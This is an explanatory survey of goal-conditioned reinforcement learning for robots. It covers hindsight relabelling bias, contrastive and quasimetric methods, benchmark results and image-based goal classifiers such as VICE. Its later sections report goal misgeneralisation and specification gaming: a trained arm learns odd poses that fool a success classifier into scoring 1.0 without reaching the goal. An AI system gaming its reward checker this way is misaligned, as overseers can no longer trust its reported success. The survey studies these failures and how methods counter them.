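Lanka and Wu proposed one of the earliest remedies for bias in HER. Their method, ARCHER, multiplies real and relabelled rewards by different weights, so that the relabelled rewards are higher. With rewards of −1 and 0, for instance, a relabelled step that doesn't reach the goal might earn −0.5 and a real one −1. They tested weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 on two simulated tasks, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target or flicks a spinner into position. ARCHER learned faster than plain HER on both, and reversing the weights slowed learning. In some experiments, plain HER eventually caught up.

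Lanka and Wu argue that relabelling wrongly assumes the policy would have chosen the same action if the substitute goal had been the real one, which is a different problem from luck. Q-learning doesn't need this assumption because it is off-policy. Their two tasks ran in a physics simulator of the kind Theorem 2 covers, so the faster learning is weak evidence that ARCHER removes hindsight bias. In the throwing example, ARCHER would make matters worse. If a relabelled success earned 2 and a real one 1, the throw would average 1.62 and the push 1.38, a wider gap than before.

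The concern about actions is justified when an update adds up the rewards from several recorded steps before using the network's estimate. This spreads information about success faster, but the total depends on later actions that the robot chose for some other goal. Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, studied this error in deterministic tasks to keep hindsight bias out of their results. The standard correction weights each record by how likely the current policy is to produce it, which makes the updates noisier. They found that some of the error is useful, because a recorded action may be better than the one the current policy would choose, so they designed their method to keep the helpful part.

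### Unbiased updates

Blier and Ollivier's own remedy, δ-DQN, separates the reward for reaching a goal from the rest of the update. After each step it does two things:

1. It raises the estimate for the goal that the current state fulfils.
2. It picks another goal at random, without regard to what happened, and moves the estimate for that goal towards the discounted value of the next state. This step includes no reward.

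The second part lowers estimates that the first part raises too far. In the ten-spot example, every throw adds a fixed amount of credit for the spot it hits and removes, on average, a tenth of the existing credit from each of the ten spots. If the fixed amount is 1, the throw's credit for a spot, q, settles where gains equal losses, at 0.1 = 0.1q, so q = 1. For the push, 0.4 = 0.1q, so q = 4. Both values are ten times the true success rates, and they rank the push above the throw.

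The method learned the task with the freezing action, on which HER had failed. But it could not learn to push a block with the simulated Fetch arm, which HER does easily. Blier and Ollivier ruled out a lack of exploration, since the arm often hit the block by chance. They suggest two causes. First, the network has to accurately represent values that are very high near the goal and very low elsewhere. Second, the updates have high variance, because a goal picked at random usually has little to do with the current step. Picking more relevant goals would help, but this is hard to do without bringing the bias back.

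HER's own variants involve a similar trade-off. The "random" strategy depends much less on the outcome of the current attempt than the others, so it should introduce less hindsight bias. Its weak results came from deterministic tasks, where this bias does not arise.

### Recording the miss as well as the hit

GCSL discards the original goal. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) restore it in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* with a method called GCSL-NF (for "negative feedback"). The method treats the actions in an attempt as good for the places it reached, and as poor for the original goal if the attempt ended far from that goal.

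This requires some way to judge what counts as far. Straight-line distance is misleading when a wall is in the way, so instead of relying on a designer-supplied formula, GCSL-NF trains a network to estimate whether two states are close. The positive training examples are pairs of states a few steps apart in the same attempt, and the negative ones are pairs many steps apart or from different attempts. The network then scores the final state and the original goal between 0 and 1, and this score becomes the target for the policy's estimate of whether its actions lead to that goal.

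Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a policy that they had first trained, for ten updates, to move right whatever the goal. GCSL never recovered, because it relabelled its rightward attempts as successes for goals on the right and then imitated them. HER with a deep Q-network did not recover either, even though HER keeps the original goals. GCSL-NF performed almost as well as a policy without the initial bias. The failure comes from too little exploration rather than from luck. Theorem 2 assumes that the robot keeps trying every action, but a robot that almost always moves right gathers little evidence about anything else.

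In another test, all the goals lay in one room of a four-room map for 20,000 attempts and then moved to the diagonally opposite room. GCSL-NF returned to its earlier accuracy, while plain GCSL did worst throughout. In a task where the robot navigated by range readings, the researchers also replaced some of its actions with random ones. GCSL-NF still learned when 2.5% or 5% of actions were random, though less successfully as the share rose, and it barely improved at 7.5%.

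Relabelling can also count an attempt that breaks a rule as a success. In one task, the agent had to travel between opposite corners of a square by way of a specified third corner. A direct trip breaks this rule, but ordinary relabelling stores it as a good way to reach its endpoint. Zhang and colleagues removed direct trips from the examples to imitate and counted them as failures. The policy then followed the rule more reliably than two versions of HER that received a penalty for every direct trip. The method still needed a hand-written check to identify these trips.

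Negative feedback reduces the error from luck but may not remove it. With one real record stored for every relabelled one (k = 1 in the first table), the throw still appears to succeed 55% of the time. Zhang and colleagues offer no formal guarantees and tested their method only in simulation. In their experiments, HER with DDPG failed to learn the Fetch pushing task, but Andrychowicz and colleagues had solved a version of it with the same combination, so differences in settings or training time may explain part of GCSL-NF's lead over HER.

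### Learning about every goal at once

In the throwing example, the bias would disappear if the robot stored every attempt with all ten goals. Each throw would then count as one success and nine failures, which gives the correct 10%, and each push towards spot 7 would count as a success for that spot 40% of the time. In Blier and Ollivier's proof, hindsight bias comes from choosing goals according to the outcome, and an update that covers every goal avoids that choice. Kaelbling's table worked this way, but with a neural network the computation needed for relabelling grows with the number of goals.

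*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, from May 2026, reduces this computation. Its method, LEO, leaves the goal out of the network's input and outputs a value for every combination of action and goal, so one pass updates all of them. With 512 goals, LEO ran 34% slower than learning about a single goal, while storing a separate copy for each goal was 264 times slower than LEO.

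The paper's main test is a version of Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and explores dungeons. Its goals include collecting one piece of wood and standing next to a particular creature. HER assumes that each state achieves one goal. That assumption fails here because a player can hold five pieces of wood while standing beside a furnace. The game also generates a new world for each attempt, so the player never sees the same view twice and a copy of an earlier view would be useless as a goal.

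On the full game, HER improved only slightly on the same algorithm without relabelling, and LEO did much better than either. But LEO often did worse on easy goals. Its network has to produce estimates for all 512 goals before one is chosen, which leaves less capacity for each. The best results came from training an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside LEO's, with LEO's estimates as guidance. On a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, HER did better than LEO alone. The paper attributes LEO's gains to the extra information in each step and does not measure how much hindsight bias LEO removes.

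LEO also needs a finite list of goals. For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the researchers divided the floor into a grid and treated each grid point as a goal. LEO beat the other methods in the smaller maze and roughly matched the best of them in the larger one. A grid becomes impractical when a goal has many dimensions. For example, if a block's position and rotation are described by seven numbers, allowing ten values for each number would produce ten million goals.

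### Goals that no attempt has reached

HER and GCSL take every substitute goal from a state the robot has already visited. LEO can update goals the robot has never reached, but every record for such a goal is a failure, so the data contain no example of how to succeed. In the Craftax experiments, the researchers chose practice goals only from those the robot had already seen fulfilled at least once, to avoid setting goals that were completely out of reach.

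A goal-conditioned network can sometimes apply what it has learned to a new goal. This works for rows of bits, where every target requires the same kind of move. It is much less likely to work for lifting a block if the robot has only pushed it, because none of the robot's attempts ends with the block in the air and pushing has not taught it to close the gripper. The first lift has to come from a lucky grip or from outside help, such as starting with the block already in the gripper.

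## How well do robots reach arbitrary goals today?

In simulation, a goal-conditioned policy can succeed reliably at one kind of task and fail completely at another. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compared six learning methods on a shared set of tasks. The best method brought a four-legged robot to its goal in a large maze 91% of the time, but all six scored 0% at arranging four cubes with a robot arm. Larger datasets and deeper networks have since made some harder tasks achievable, also in simulation.

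The methods differ mainly in how they estimate which actions lead to a goal. Some use the value networks or imitation described above. Others learn to predict likely futures, treat values as distances, or split a long trip into short ones.

### Contrastive reinforcement learning

HER relabels attempts, recomputes their rewards and trains a value network on the results. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a robot can learn from relabelled attempts without computing any rewards. The method trains a network called the critic to distinguish states that followed an action from states picked at random. If a push often gets the block to the mark, the critic gives that push a high score for that goal.

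One round of training runs as follows:

1. Pick a state s and the action a that the robot took there from memory.
2. Pick a state g⁺ that the same attempt reached later. The gap is random, and short gaps are the most likely. With a discount of 0.99, the average gap is 100 steps.
3. Pick another state g⁻ from a random point in memory.
4. Adjust the critic f to score g⁺ higher and g⁻ lower.
5. Adjust the policy to choose actions with a high score f(s, a, g) for whatever goal g it receives.

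In step 4, the critic maximises the average of

log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. One network converts the state and action into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for the goal. The score f is the inner product of the two lists: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results.

This objective makes the critic estimate how likely each goal is. After action a in state s, a state g turns up as a true future at the rate p(g | s, a). It turns up as a random state at the rate p(g), which is how common it is in memory overall. The best possible guess that g is a true future is therefore p(g | s, a) / (p(g | s, a) + p(g)). Setting σ(f) equal to this guess gives

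exp f(s, a, g) = p(g | s, a) / p(g)

For a given goal, p(g) is the same for every action, so the action with the highest score is the one most likely to lead to that goal. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that p(g | s, a) is also a value function, whose reward at each step is 1 − γ times the probability of being at the goal on the next step. The designer doesn't have to write a distance formula or set a tolerance for training, but researchers still need a success test to evaluate the finished policy.

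The critic also ranks the throw and the push from the previous section correctly. If the robot throws in half of its attempts and pushes towards spot 7 in 5%, the block ends at spot 7 in 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 7% of attempts. The throw's ratio is 0.1/0.07 = 1.4 and the push's is 0.4/0.07 = 5.7. Throws that land elsewhere count against the throw here because they lower p(spot 7 | throw).

In longer tasks, p(g | s, a) depends on what the robot does after action a. Like imitation, the critic averages this over all the goals the robot was pursuing. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that their method approximately improves the policy, but the proof requires discarding relabelled attempts in the same way as the corrected form of imitation. They left this step out of their main experiments because it could hurt performance.

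One study compared contrastive learning with hindsight experience replay, imitation, and a network that predicts future states directly. Only contrastive learning solved the hardest task, in which an arm moves an object from one bin to another without demonstrations or shaped rewards. It also did best on two pushing tasks. The predictive network did best at walking a four-legged robot through a U-shaped maze, where the goal was just two coordinates. When the robot saw only camera images, contrastive learning succeeded less than half the time at the bin task and one of the pushing tasks, but the other methods made no progress on either.

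### Values as distances

Like Kaelbling's DG learning, quasimetric methods estimate d(s, g), the number of steps from state s to goal g on the shortest route. That route can't be longer than a detour through some third state w, so

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

Quasimetric methods use networks that automatically satisfy the triangle inequality, so the estimate for a long trip can't exceed the sum of the estimates for the two shorter trips that make it up. Unlike an ordinary distance, a quasimetric allows the return trip to have a different length. For example, a robot can push a block off a table in a moment but may need a long time to put it back.

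According to *Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2024), d satisfies the triangle inequality when goals are complete states. The inequality can fail when a goal specifies only the block's position. Suppose the arm can push the block quickly from A to B, and quickly from B to C if the gripper starts on the correct side. Pushing it from A to C may still take much longer than the two pushes combined, because the gripper arrives at B on the wrong side.

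Counting steps also helps to explain why rewarding arrival can work better than penalising straight-line distance. Suppose a goal lies 3 m away behind a wall. One route takes six steps, and the robot's distance from the goal after each step is 4, 5, 5, 4, 2 and 0 m. Another takes ten steps, with the robot 2 m away after each of the first eight, then 1 m and 0 m. If the robot loses one point per metre of distance after every step, it loses 20 points on the fast route and 17 on the slow one, so it learns the slow one. A reward of −1 for each step that ends short of the goal totals −5 for the fast route and −9 for the slow one.

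This fault comes from measuring distance in metres, and other distance rewards avoid it. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019) proves that, under its assumptions, a robot penalised by its learned distance from the goal, measured in steps, still ends up taking the shortest path. *Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards* (Valieva, 2024) identifies a condition under which a shaped reward preserves the triangle inequality. In tests on 12 control tasks, shaped rewards that met this condition led to better results than sparse rewards.

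*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) also uses distances in steps, encoding a goal by its distance from every other state. In principle, this encoding contains everything a policy needs to reach the goal, and it leaves out irrelevant changes in the surroundings. It consistently improved results on 20 OGBench tasks.

### Six methods on the same tasks

OGBench tests offline learning, in which the robot learns only from a fixed set of recordings. It has 85 datasets from eight kinds of simulated environment, including mazes, a robot arm with cubes or buttons, and a drawing game. Each goal is a complete state, but the success test checks only the part relevant to the task. An attempt ends when the robot passes this test, so the robot doesn't have to stay at the goal.

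The recordings show varied behaviour that isn't aimed at any particular task. In the cube datasets, for instance, a scripted arm repeatedly picks up a random cube and puts it somewhere else. The test goals require the arm to stack cubes or swap their places. The longest maze task needs about 3,000 steps, compared with about 50 for the Fetch arm's tasks.

The hierarchical method, HIQL, uses a high-level policy to pick a subgoal on the way to the goal and a low-level policy to pick the actions that lead to the subgoal. The table gives average success rates in per cent for five of the six methods. It omits the sixth, GCIVL, which is a variant of the value-learning method and did not come first on any of these tasks.

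| Task | Imitation (GCBC) | Value learning (GCIQL) | Quasimetric (QRL) | Contrastive (CRL) | Subgoals (HIQL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 24 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Same maze, short recordings only | 3 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| Maze of the same size with random teleporters | 26 | 35 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 65 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
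| Arm, one cube | 6 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 15 |
| Arm, two cubes | 1 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Arm, three cubes | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Arm, four cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm, puzzle with 9 buttons | 2 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Arm, puzzle with 20 buttons | 0 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Each task has five start-goal pairs, so a method that always reached one goal and never the other four would score 20%. Park and colleagues listed the humanoid's giant maze, the three cubes, the 20-button puzzle and the hardest drawing task among the tasks that no method had solved to any useful degree.

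Contrastive learning's success rate dropped from 83% to 11% when each recording covered only a short stretch of the maze and the robot had to combine up to eight of them to reach a distant goal. The critic learns what followed in the recordings, and none of them covered the whole route. HIQL, which tries to estimate the best possible values, dropped only to 67%.

Contrastive learning did best on the tasks with teleporters, which send a robot to one of three places at random, including a dead end. Park and colleagues explain that HIQL's value estimates give too much weight to lucky outcomes, an error related to hindsight bias, while the contrastive critic learns how often each outcome occurred.

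Testing several goals changed the ranking of the methods. In an older benchmark that tested the large maze with a single start and goal, value learning beat the quasimetric method by 64% to 37%. In OGBench, which used five goals and different recordings, the quasimetric method won by 75% to 34%.

Park and colleagues used a separate dataset for the one-cube task to test how the quality of the recordings affected success. They varied how much random noise they added to the scripted arm's movements. Unexpectedly, success was 99% with the right amount of noise and 6% with none. They think variety may matter much more than skill in such data, because a perfect arm visits few of the states a learner might reach.

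### Why distant goals are harder

A value network learns its estimate for each state from its own estimate for the next state, so an error near the goal passes back to all the states before it. If every update adds a small error in the same direction, the errors accumulate with distance from the goal.

Discounting limits the total error but makes good actions harder to tell from bad ones. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount of 0.99, wasting one step at distance d lowers the value by only 0.99ᵈ. Suppose each update adds an error of 0.001.

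| Steps to the goal | Cost of one wasted step | Accumulated error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.10 |

The errors affect the robot's choice only if they differ between actions. They usually do, and at 500 steps even a small difference can make the wasteful action look better. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) similarly analyzes how the difference between success and failure fades with distance until estimation errors hide it.

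In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated combination lock. The lock is a row of up to 4,096 states. In each state, one of two actions moves the learner forward one state and the other sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before using the network's estimate. In the longest lock, the second version reduces the chain of estimates from about 4,096 links to 64.

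Ordinary Q-learning got worse faster as the lock grew longer. Its individual updates were about as accurate as those of the 64-step version, but its value estimates were much less accurate, with larger errors in states further from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

### A billion recorded steps

Park and colleagues then tested whether more data would solve the problem. They used up to a billion recorded steps per task, 1,000 times the usual amount, on four hard OGBench tasks: the humanoid's giant maze, puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and a new task with eight cubes. They also made the tasks easier by giving the robot exact coordinates instead of images, including only the relevant details in the goals, and removing some test goals that might have required the robot to generalise beyond the recordings.

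None of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. A network up to 35 times larger, which took eight days to train, improved some results but didn't master the tasks. In the humanoid's maze, contrastive learning did much better than the methods that learn from their own estimates, which fits the explanation that errors in those estimates accumulate.

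Shortening the chain of estimates helped on many tasks. Subgoals helped on others, and without them even a nonzero success rate was hard to achieve with eight cubes. The researchers combined the two ideas in a method called SHARSA, which chooses an action in three steps:

1. A high-level policy, trained by imitating the recordings, proposes several states that the robot could reach a fixed number of steps later.
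2. A value network scores each proposal by how useful it would be for reaching the final goal, and SHARSA keeps the best one.
3. A low-level policy, also trained by imitation, picks an action that leads towards this subgoal.

Only SHARSA and a close variant achieved more than trivial success on all four tasks, and no method reached 100% on every task. SHARSA relies on the recorded actions being nearly optimal over short stretches. If the robot in a recording wanders for 20 steps before moving a cube, the value network includes all 20 in its estimate of how many steps the move takes.

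### Deeper networks

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, made the network deeper instead. Most reinforcement learning on numerical states uses two to five layers, but they trained contrastive learners with up to 1,024. The learners trained in simulation on data they collected themselves. The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends near its goal, so time spent travelling there lowers it.

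| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, pushing (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Arm, picking from a bin (hard version) | 38 | 219 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The last row shows an improvement of about 1,000 times, but the robot still spends only 6% of the attempt near its goal. The deep contrastive learner did better than all the other methods on eight of the ten tasks. The Q-learning methods, including two that used HER, did not improve with more than four layers.

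Performance often jumped at a particular network depth instead of rising steadily. With a four-layer network, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 layers it walked there upright. In the U-shaped maze, where a wall stands between the robot and the goal, the humanoid struggled and collapsed with a 64-layer network but learned to vault over the wall with 256 layers.

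Part of the improvement comes from better value estimates. In one maze, a four-legged robot must first move away from its goal. The four-layer critic gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer critic gave high values along the actual route.

Deep networks also explore better. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow learner on identical data collected by a third network. When the third network was deep, the deep learner did better than the shallow one. When it was shallow, both learners did poorly because the data covered too little of the environment. This may be why depth did not help networks learn from fixed recordings. On two of three OGBench tasks, contrastive learning did much worse with 64 layers than with four.

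### Simulation and physical robots

All of these scores come from simulation, which allows far more practice than a physical robot could easily get. Wang and colleagues used between 100 million and 400 million steps per task, spread over 512 simulated robots running at once. At 25 actions a second, the rate of the pushing task, a single physical robot would need 46 days of continuous operation for 100 million steps and about 15 months for the billion recorded steps.

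The physical tests described earlier, on a Fetch arm and a Franka arm, were much smaller. The Franka arm also received instructions in words instead of goal states. Neither test shows how well a physical robot would do on a task with several objects and thousands of steps.

### Does the robot pursue the goal it receives?

A robot can fail at an unfamiliar goal in two ways. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralisation, where a policy acts incompetently in new conditions, from goal misgeneralisation, where it acts competently but towards a goal nobody intended.

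Early experiments on goal misgeneralisation used agents that learned from one fixed reward and were not given a goal as an input. Any goal they pursued was implicit in the trained network. For example, a game character that always finds a coin at the right-hand end of a level can learn to run right, which fails when the coin is elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested agents trained on Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels to encourage general skills. The agents still failed in slightly modified versions of the games. More varied training reduced the problem in some cases, because it helped the agents separate the reward from things that merely accompanied it.

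Varied training may not be enough if the informative situations are rare. Suppose the coin is moved in 1% of practice levels. An agent that always runs right loses at most 1% of its average reward, so training may not correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimises the largest regret across levels, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent earns. This gap is large in levels with a moved coin, however rare those levels are. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly chosen levels, but they did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

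A goal-conditioned policy can't do well in training without using its goals, because they vary. This gives it some protection, but only against errors in the parts of the goal that vary. In the pushing task, every target lies at table height, so the network never needs to use the height. If a user asked for a point in the air, the arm might push the block to the spot on the table below it.

Wang and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze on goals at most 3 units from its starting point, then tested it on goals up to 6 units away. A four-layer network reached only the nearest test goal, 4 units away, but a 64-layer network sometimes reached the furthest, so it had combined short trips into a longer one. The smaller network's failures look like a lack of capability, but a success rate alone can't confirm this because it doesn't record what the robot was trying to do when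 it missed.

A better check is to change only the goal. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) calls a policy consistent if it is better at reaching a goal when given that goal than when given a different one. Suppose an arm puts a block on the left mark in 60% of attempts when that mark is the goal, and in 55% when the right mark is the goal. The policy passes this test for the left mark, but the goal has little effect on where the block ends up.

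## How can a goal be shown as a picture, and how does the robot know it has arrived?

In a simulator, the program reads the block's coordinates directly, so the achieved-goal mapping φ only copies three numbers. A physical robot instead has camera images and joint readings. Engineers can add a vision system that finds the block, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did for their Fetch arm, or a special sensor. Singh (2019) mentions thermal cameras for tracking fluids in the Berkeley AI Research blog post *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*. But each new task then needs new equipment. The paper behind the post, *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), argues that a hand-written reward tends to bring back the perception system that learning directly from images was supposed to replace.

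A goal image makes the equipment unnecessary. A person arranges the scene as it should end up, photographs it and gives the photograph to the robot. Singh's examples are a glass with a certain amount of wine in it, a pile of folded clothes and a laid table, which are all easier to show than to define with coordinates.

The photograph also contains things the person may not care about, such as the arm's position and the shadows on the table. In the pushing task, φ kept only the block's position, whereas a photograph includes everything the camera can capture. It still leaves out how fast the block is moving and whatever is behind the arm. The robot therefore needs a way to judge how well its current view matches the goal image, and which differences matter.

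### Why comparing pixels fails

The simplest measure subtracts one image from the other, pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) reject this measure because similar arrangements of objects can produce very different images.

In an invented example, an image has 64 by 64 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The table has a brightness of 0.8. A dark block with a brightness of 0.2 covers 16 pixels, and the robot's arm, with a brightness of 0.3, covers 300.

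| What the camera shows, compared with the goal image | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|
| Block 10 cm from the mark, everything else the same | 11.5 |
| Block 30 cm from the mark, everything else the same | 11.5 |
| Block on the mark, every pixel brighter by 0.06 | 14.7 |
| Block on the mark, arm somewhere else | 150 |

The first two rows are equal because, once the block no longer overlaps its target, 32 pixels differ however far away it is. Moving the block 20 cm closer therefore doesn't improve the robot's score. In the third row, a small change in the lighting lowers the score more than missing the target does. The arm affects the score 13 times as much as the block because it covers more of the image. A perfect match still has the best score, 0, but the robot can get most of the way to 0 by copying the arm's pose and leaving the block alone.

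### Comparing learned codes

Nair and colleagues compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and compare the codes. They use a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an image s into a code z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code. Training maximises

E[log p(s | z)] − β · KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image accurately. The second, KL, measures how far the encoder's codes for an image differ from a standard bell-shaped distribution, and β sets the weight of this term. The KL term keeps the codes close together, so that a code picked at random from the distribution usually decodes into a plausible image.

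Their method, reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), works as follows:

1. The robot moves about at random and records images, which the researchers use to train the autoencoder. They used 100 images for a simulated reaching task and 10,000 for the other simulated tasks.
2. The program picks a random code z_g as a practice goal, and the robot tries to reach it.
3. After each step, the reward is −|e(s′) − z_g|, the negative distance between the code of the new image and the code of the goal.
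4. The program relabels the stored steps with other goals, recomputes the rewards and trains the value network and the policy.
5. From time to time, the program trains the autoencoder further on the new images, because a better policy reaches places that random movement did not.

To use the finished policy, a person supplies a photograph and the encoder converts it into a code.

The random codes can also serve as substitute goals in relabelling, because a reward based on distance is informative for any goal. HER's sparse reward is uninformative for most goals that the attempt didn't reach. RIG takes half of its substitute goals from the random codes and half from later in the same attempt. In a simulated pushing task, this mixture worked much better than either source alone.

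In the same task, the robot learned faster from distances between codes than from pixel differences, with the rest of the method unchanged. RIG performed almost as well as a version that received the true positions of the objects. With two pucks, it did better than that version, probably because the robot could get stuck when its reward was the distance to the pucks' true positions. A policy trained with two pucks also worked with one or none. An image has the same number of pixels however many objects it shows, while a list of coordinates would change length with the number of objects.

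Nair and colleagues then trained a physical Sawyer arm with only camera images as input. Reaching took about an hour of practice, and pushing a puck took 25,000 steps. They measured the final pushing error by hand in 15 test attempts, and it averaged 4.5 cm for RIG and 14.9 cm for HER with pixel differences as its reward. This is a large improvement, but the simulated Fetch arm's pushing task allows an error of only 5 cm. RIG's error had a standard deviation of 2.5 cm, so it would often fail that test. During training, the researchers could see only that the codes were getting closer to the goal's code, so they needed a separate measurement to find out how close the puck was.

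The code can still leave out something important. The decoder's training adds up errors over all pixels, so it does little to make the encoder represent an object that covers only a few of them. If the code omits a small screw, the robot gets the same reward wherever the screw ends up. Random codes can also decode into impossible scenes. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) criticises RIG for training on goals that are physically implausible or out of reach, and says that a later version, which takes the current scene into account when choosing goals, only partly solves this.

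### A classifier that judges success

A distance shows whether the robot is getting closer to the goal, but someone still has to decide how close counts as success, and a distance between codes has no obvious meaning in centimetres. A success classifier is a network that directly estimates the probability that an image shows the finished task. It learns from two sets of images, one showing the finished task and one showing anything else. The robot receives the estimated probability as its reward.

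A set of goal images can also convey more than a single image. If the arm is in a different place in each picture and the mug is always on the coaster, the classifier can learn to ignore the arm. The pictures can also show different acceptable results. In one task Singh describes, a robot has to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. It learned to choose a slot based on where the book started, usually the nearest one. With a single photograph, it would have had to aim for the slot in the picture.

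The weakness lies in the second set, the images of failures. Singh describes a robot arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker, with a classifier's output as its reward. After training, the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 while the object was still off the marker. The arm had learned to move in a peculiar way that produced images unlike any of the failures in the classifier's training set.

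This is specification gaming, like the flipped Lego brick, but nobody had written a faulty formula. Training determines a classifier's output for images similar to its examples. Its output for other images is largely due to chance, and reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts one unfamiliar image in a thousand. A person who checks 100 such images has a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. A robot that produces 25,000 of them will find about 25 that are wrongly accepted, and its training then makes the actions that led to them more likely. Singh says that to prevent this, the user would have to supply examples of failure in advance from every part of the space the robot might visit.

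### Using the robot's own attempts as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed getting the examples of failure from the robot. Their method, VICE, repeats three steps:

1. The robot acts with its current policy, and the program records the results.
2. The program trains the classifier to distinguish the user's goal images from the robot's images, all of which count as failures.
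3. The program trains the policy to get a higher score from the new classifier.

When the arm adopts an odd pose that scores well, images of that pose join the failure examples, and the next round of training lowers their score. The robot's own images serve as the failures, so the user doesn't have to supply any. This repeats until the classifier can no longer distinguish the robot's images from the user's.

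Counting all of the robot's images as failures seems to punish success too. For an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of images from each source, the best possible output for a given kind of image is

D = u / (u + r)

where u is the share of the user's images that are of this kind and r is the share of the robot's. Suppose all the user's images show the object on the marker. If 5% of the robot's do, D is 1/1.05, or 0.95. If all of them do, D drops to 0.5. The odd pose appears in none of the user's images, so its D is 0, and success still scores higher. But an output of 0.5 no longer means that the robot has an even chance of having succeeded.

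VICE corrects for this by building the robot's behaviour into the classifier, whose output is D = f/(f + π). Here f is a learned score for the state and action, and π is the probability that the policy takes that action. The reward, log D − log(1 − D), simplifies to log f − log π. The log f term is higher for results that resemble the user's examples, and the −log π term is higher for actions the policy seldom takes, which keeps the robot trying different things.

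In simulation, Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose failure examples came from a robot moving at random. They also trained a learner with a reward of 1 inside the true goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a point through a maze, from images | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
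| Walk a four-legged robot to a goal 3 m away | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Push a cylinder with an arm, from images | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the four-legged robot finished further from its goal, on average, than it had started. VICE beat even the true reward on two of the tasks. Its lead is clear in the pushing task but uncertain with the four-legged robot, whose runs varied widely. Fu and colleagues explain that the output of VICE's classifier rises gradually as the robot approaches the goal, which guides learning as a shaped reward does.

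### Arriving once or staying there

These results are for a version of VICE in which the robot has to succeed at least once during an attempt. Fu and colleagues also describe a version in which it has to succeed at every step. Unlike the simulator in the pushing task, the classifier gives only a probability p of success at each moment. The chance of succeeding at least once from now on is

P(now or later) = p + (1 − p) · P(later)

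If the chance of success, p, is 0.3 at each of three independent steps, the chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The chance of succeeding at all three steps is 0.3³, or about 3%.

The choice of rule affects behaviour. When a simulated arm had to throw a block at a target, the closest approach averaged 0.25 under the "at least once" rule and 0.36 under the "every step" rule, although the average distance over the attempt was about the same. Fu and colleagues consider the "at least once" rule more suitable for most tasks with a goal. But when the probabilities come from a learned classifier, one mistakenly high output is enough to make the whole attempt look successful under this rule.

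### Asking a person about selected images

VICE needs many examples of success. Fu and colleagues used 500 for the four-legged robot, 1,000 for the maze and 10,000 for pushing, which is a lot of photographs for someone to take. For physical robots, Singh and his collaborators combined VICE with labels that the user provides during training. The program uses the classifier's estimates to select an image from the robot's practice, and the user labels it as a success or a failure. They call the combined method VICE-RAQ, where RAQ stands for reinforcement learning with active goal queries.

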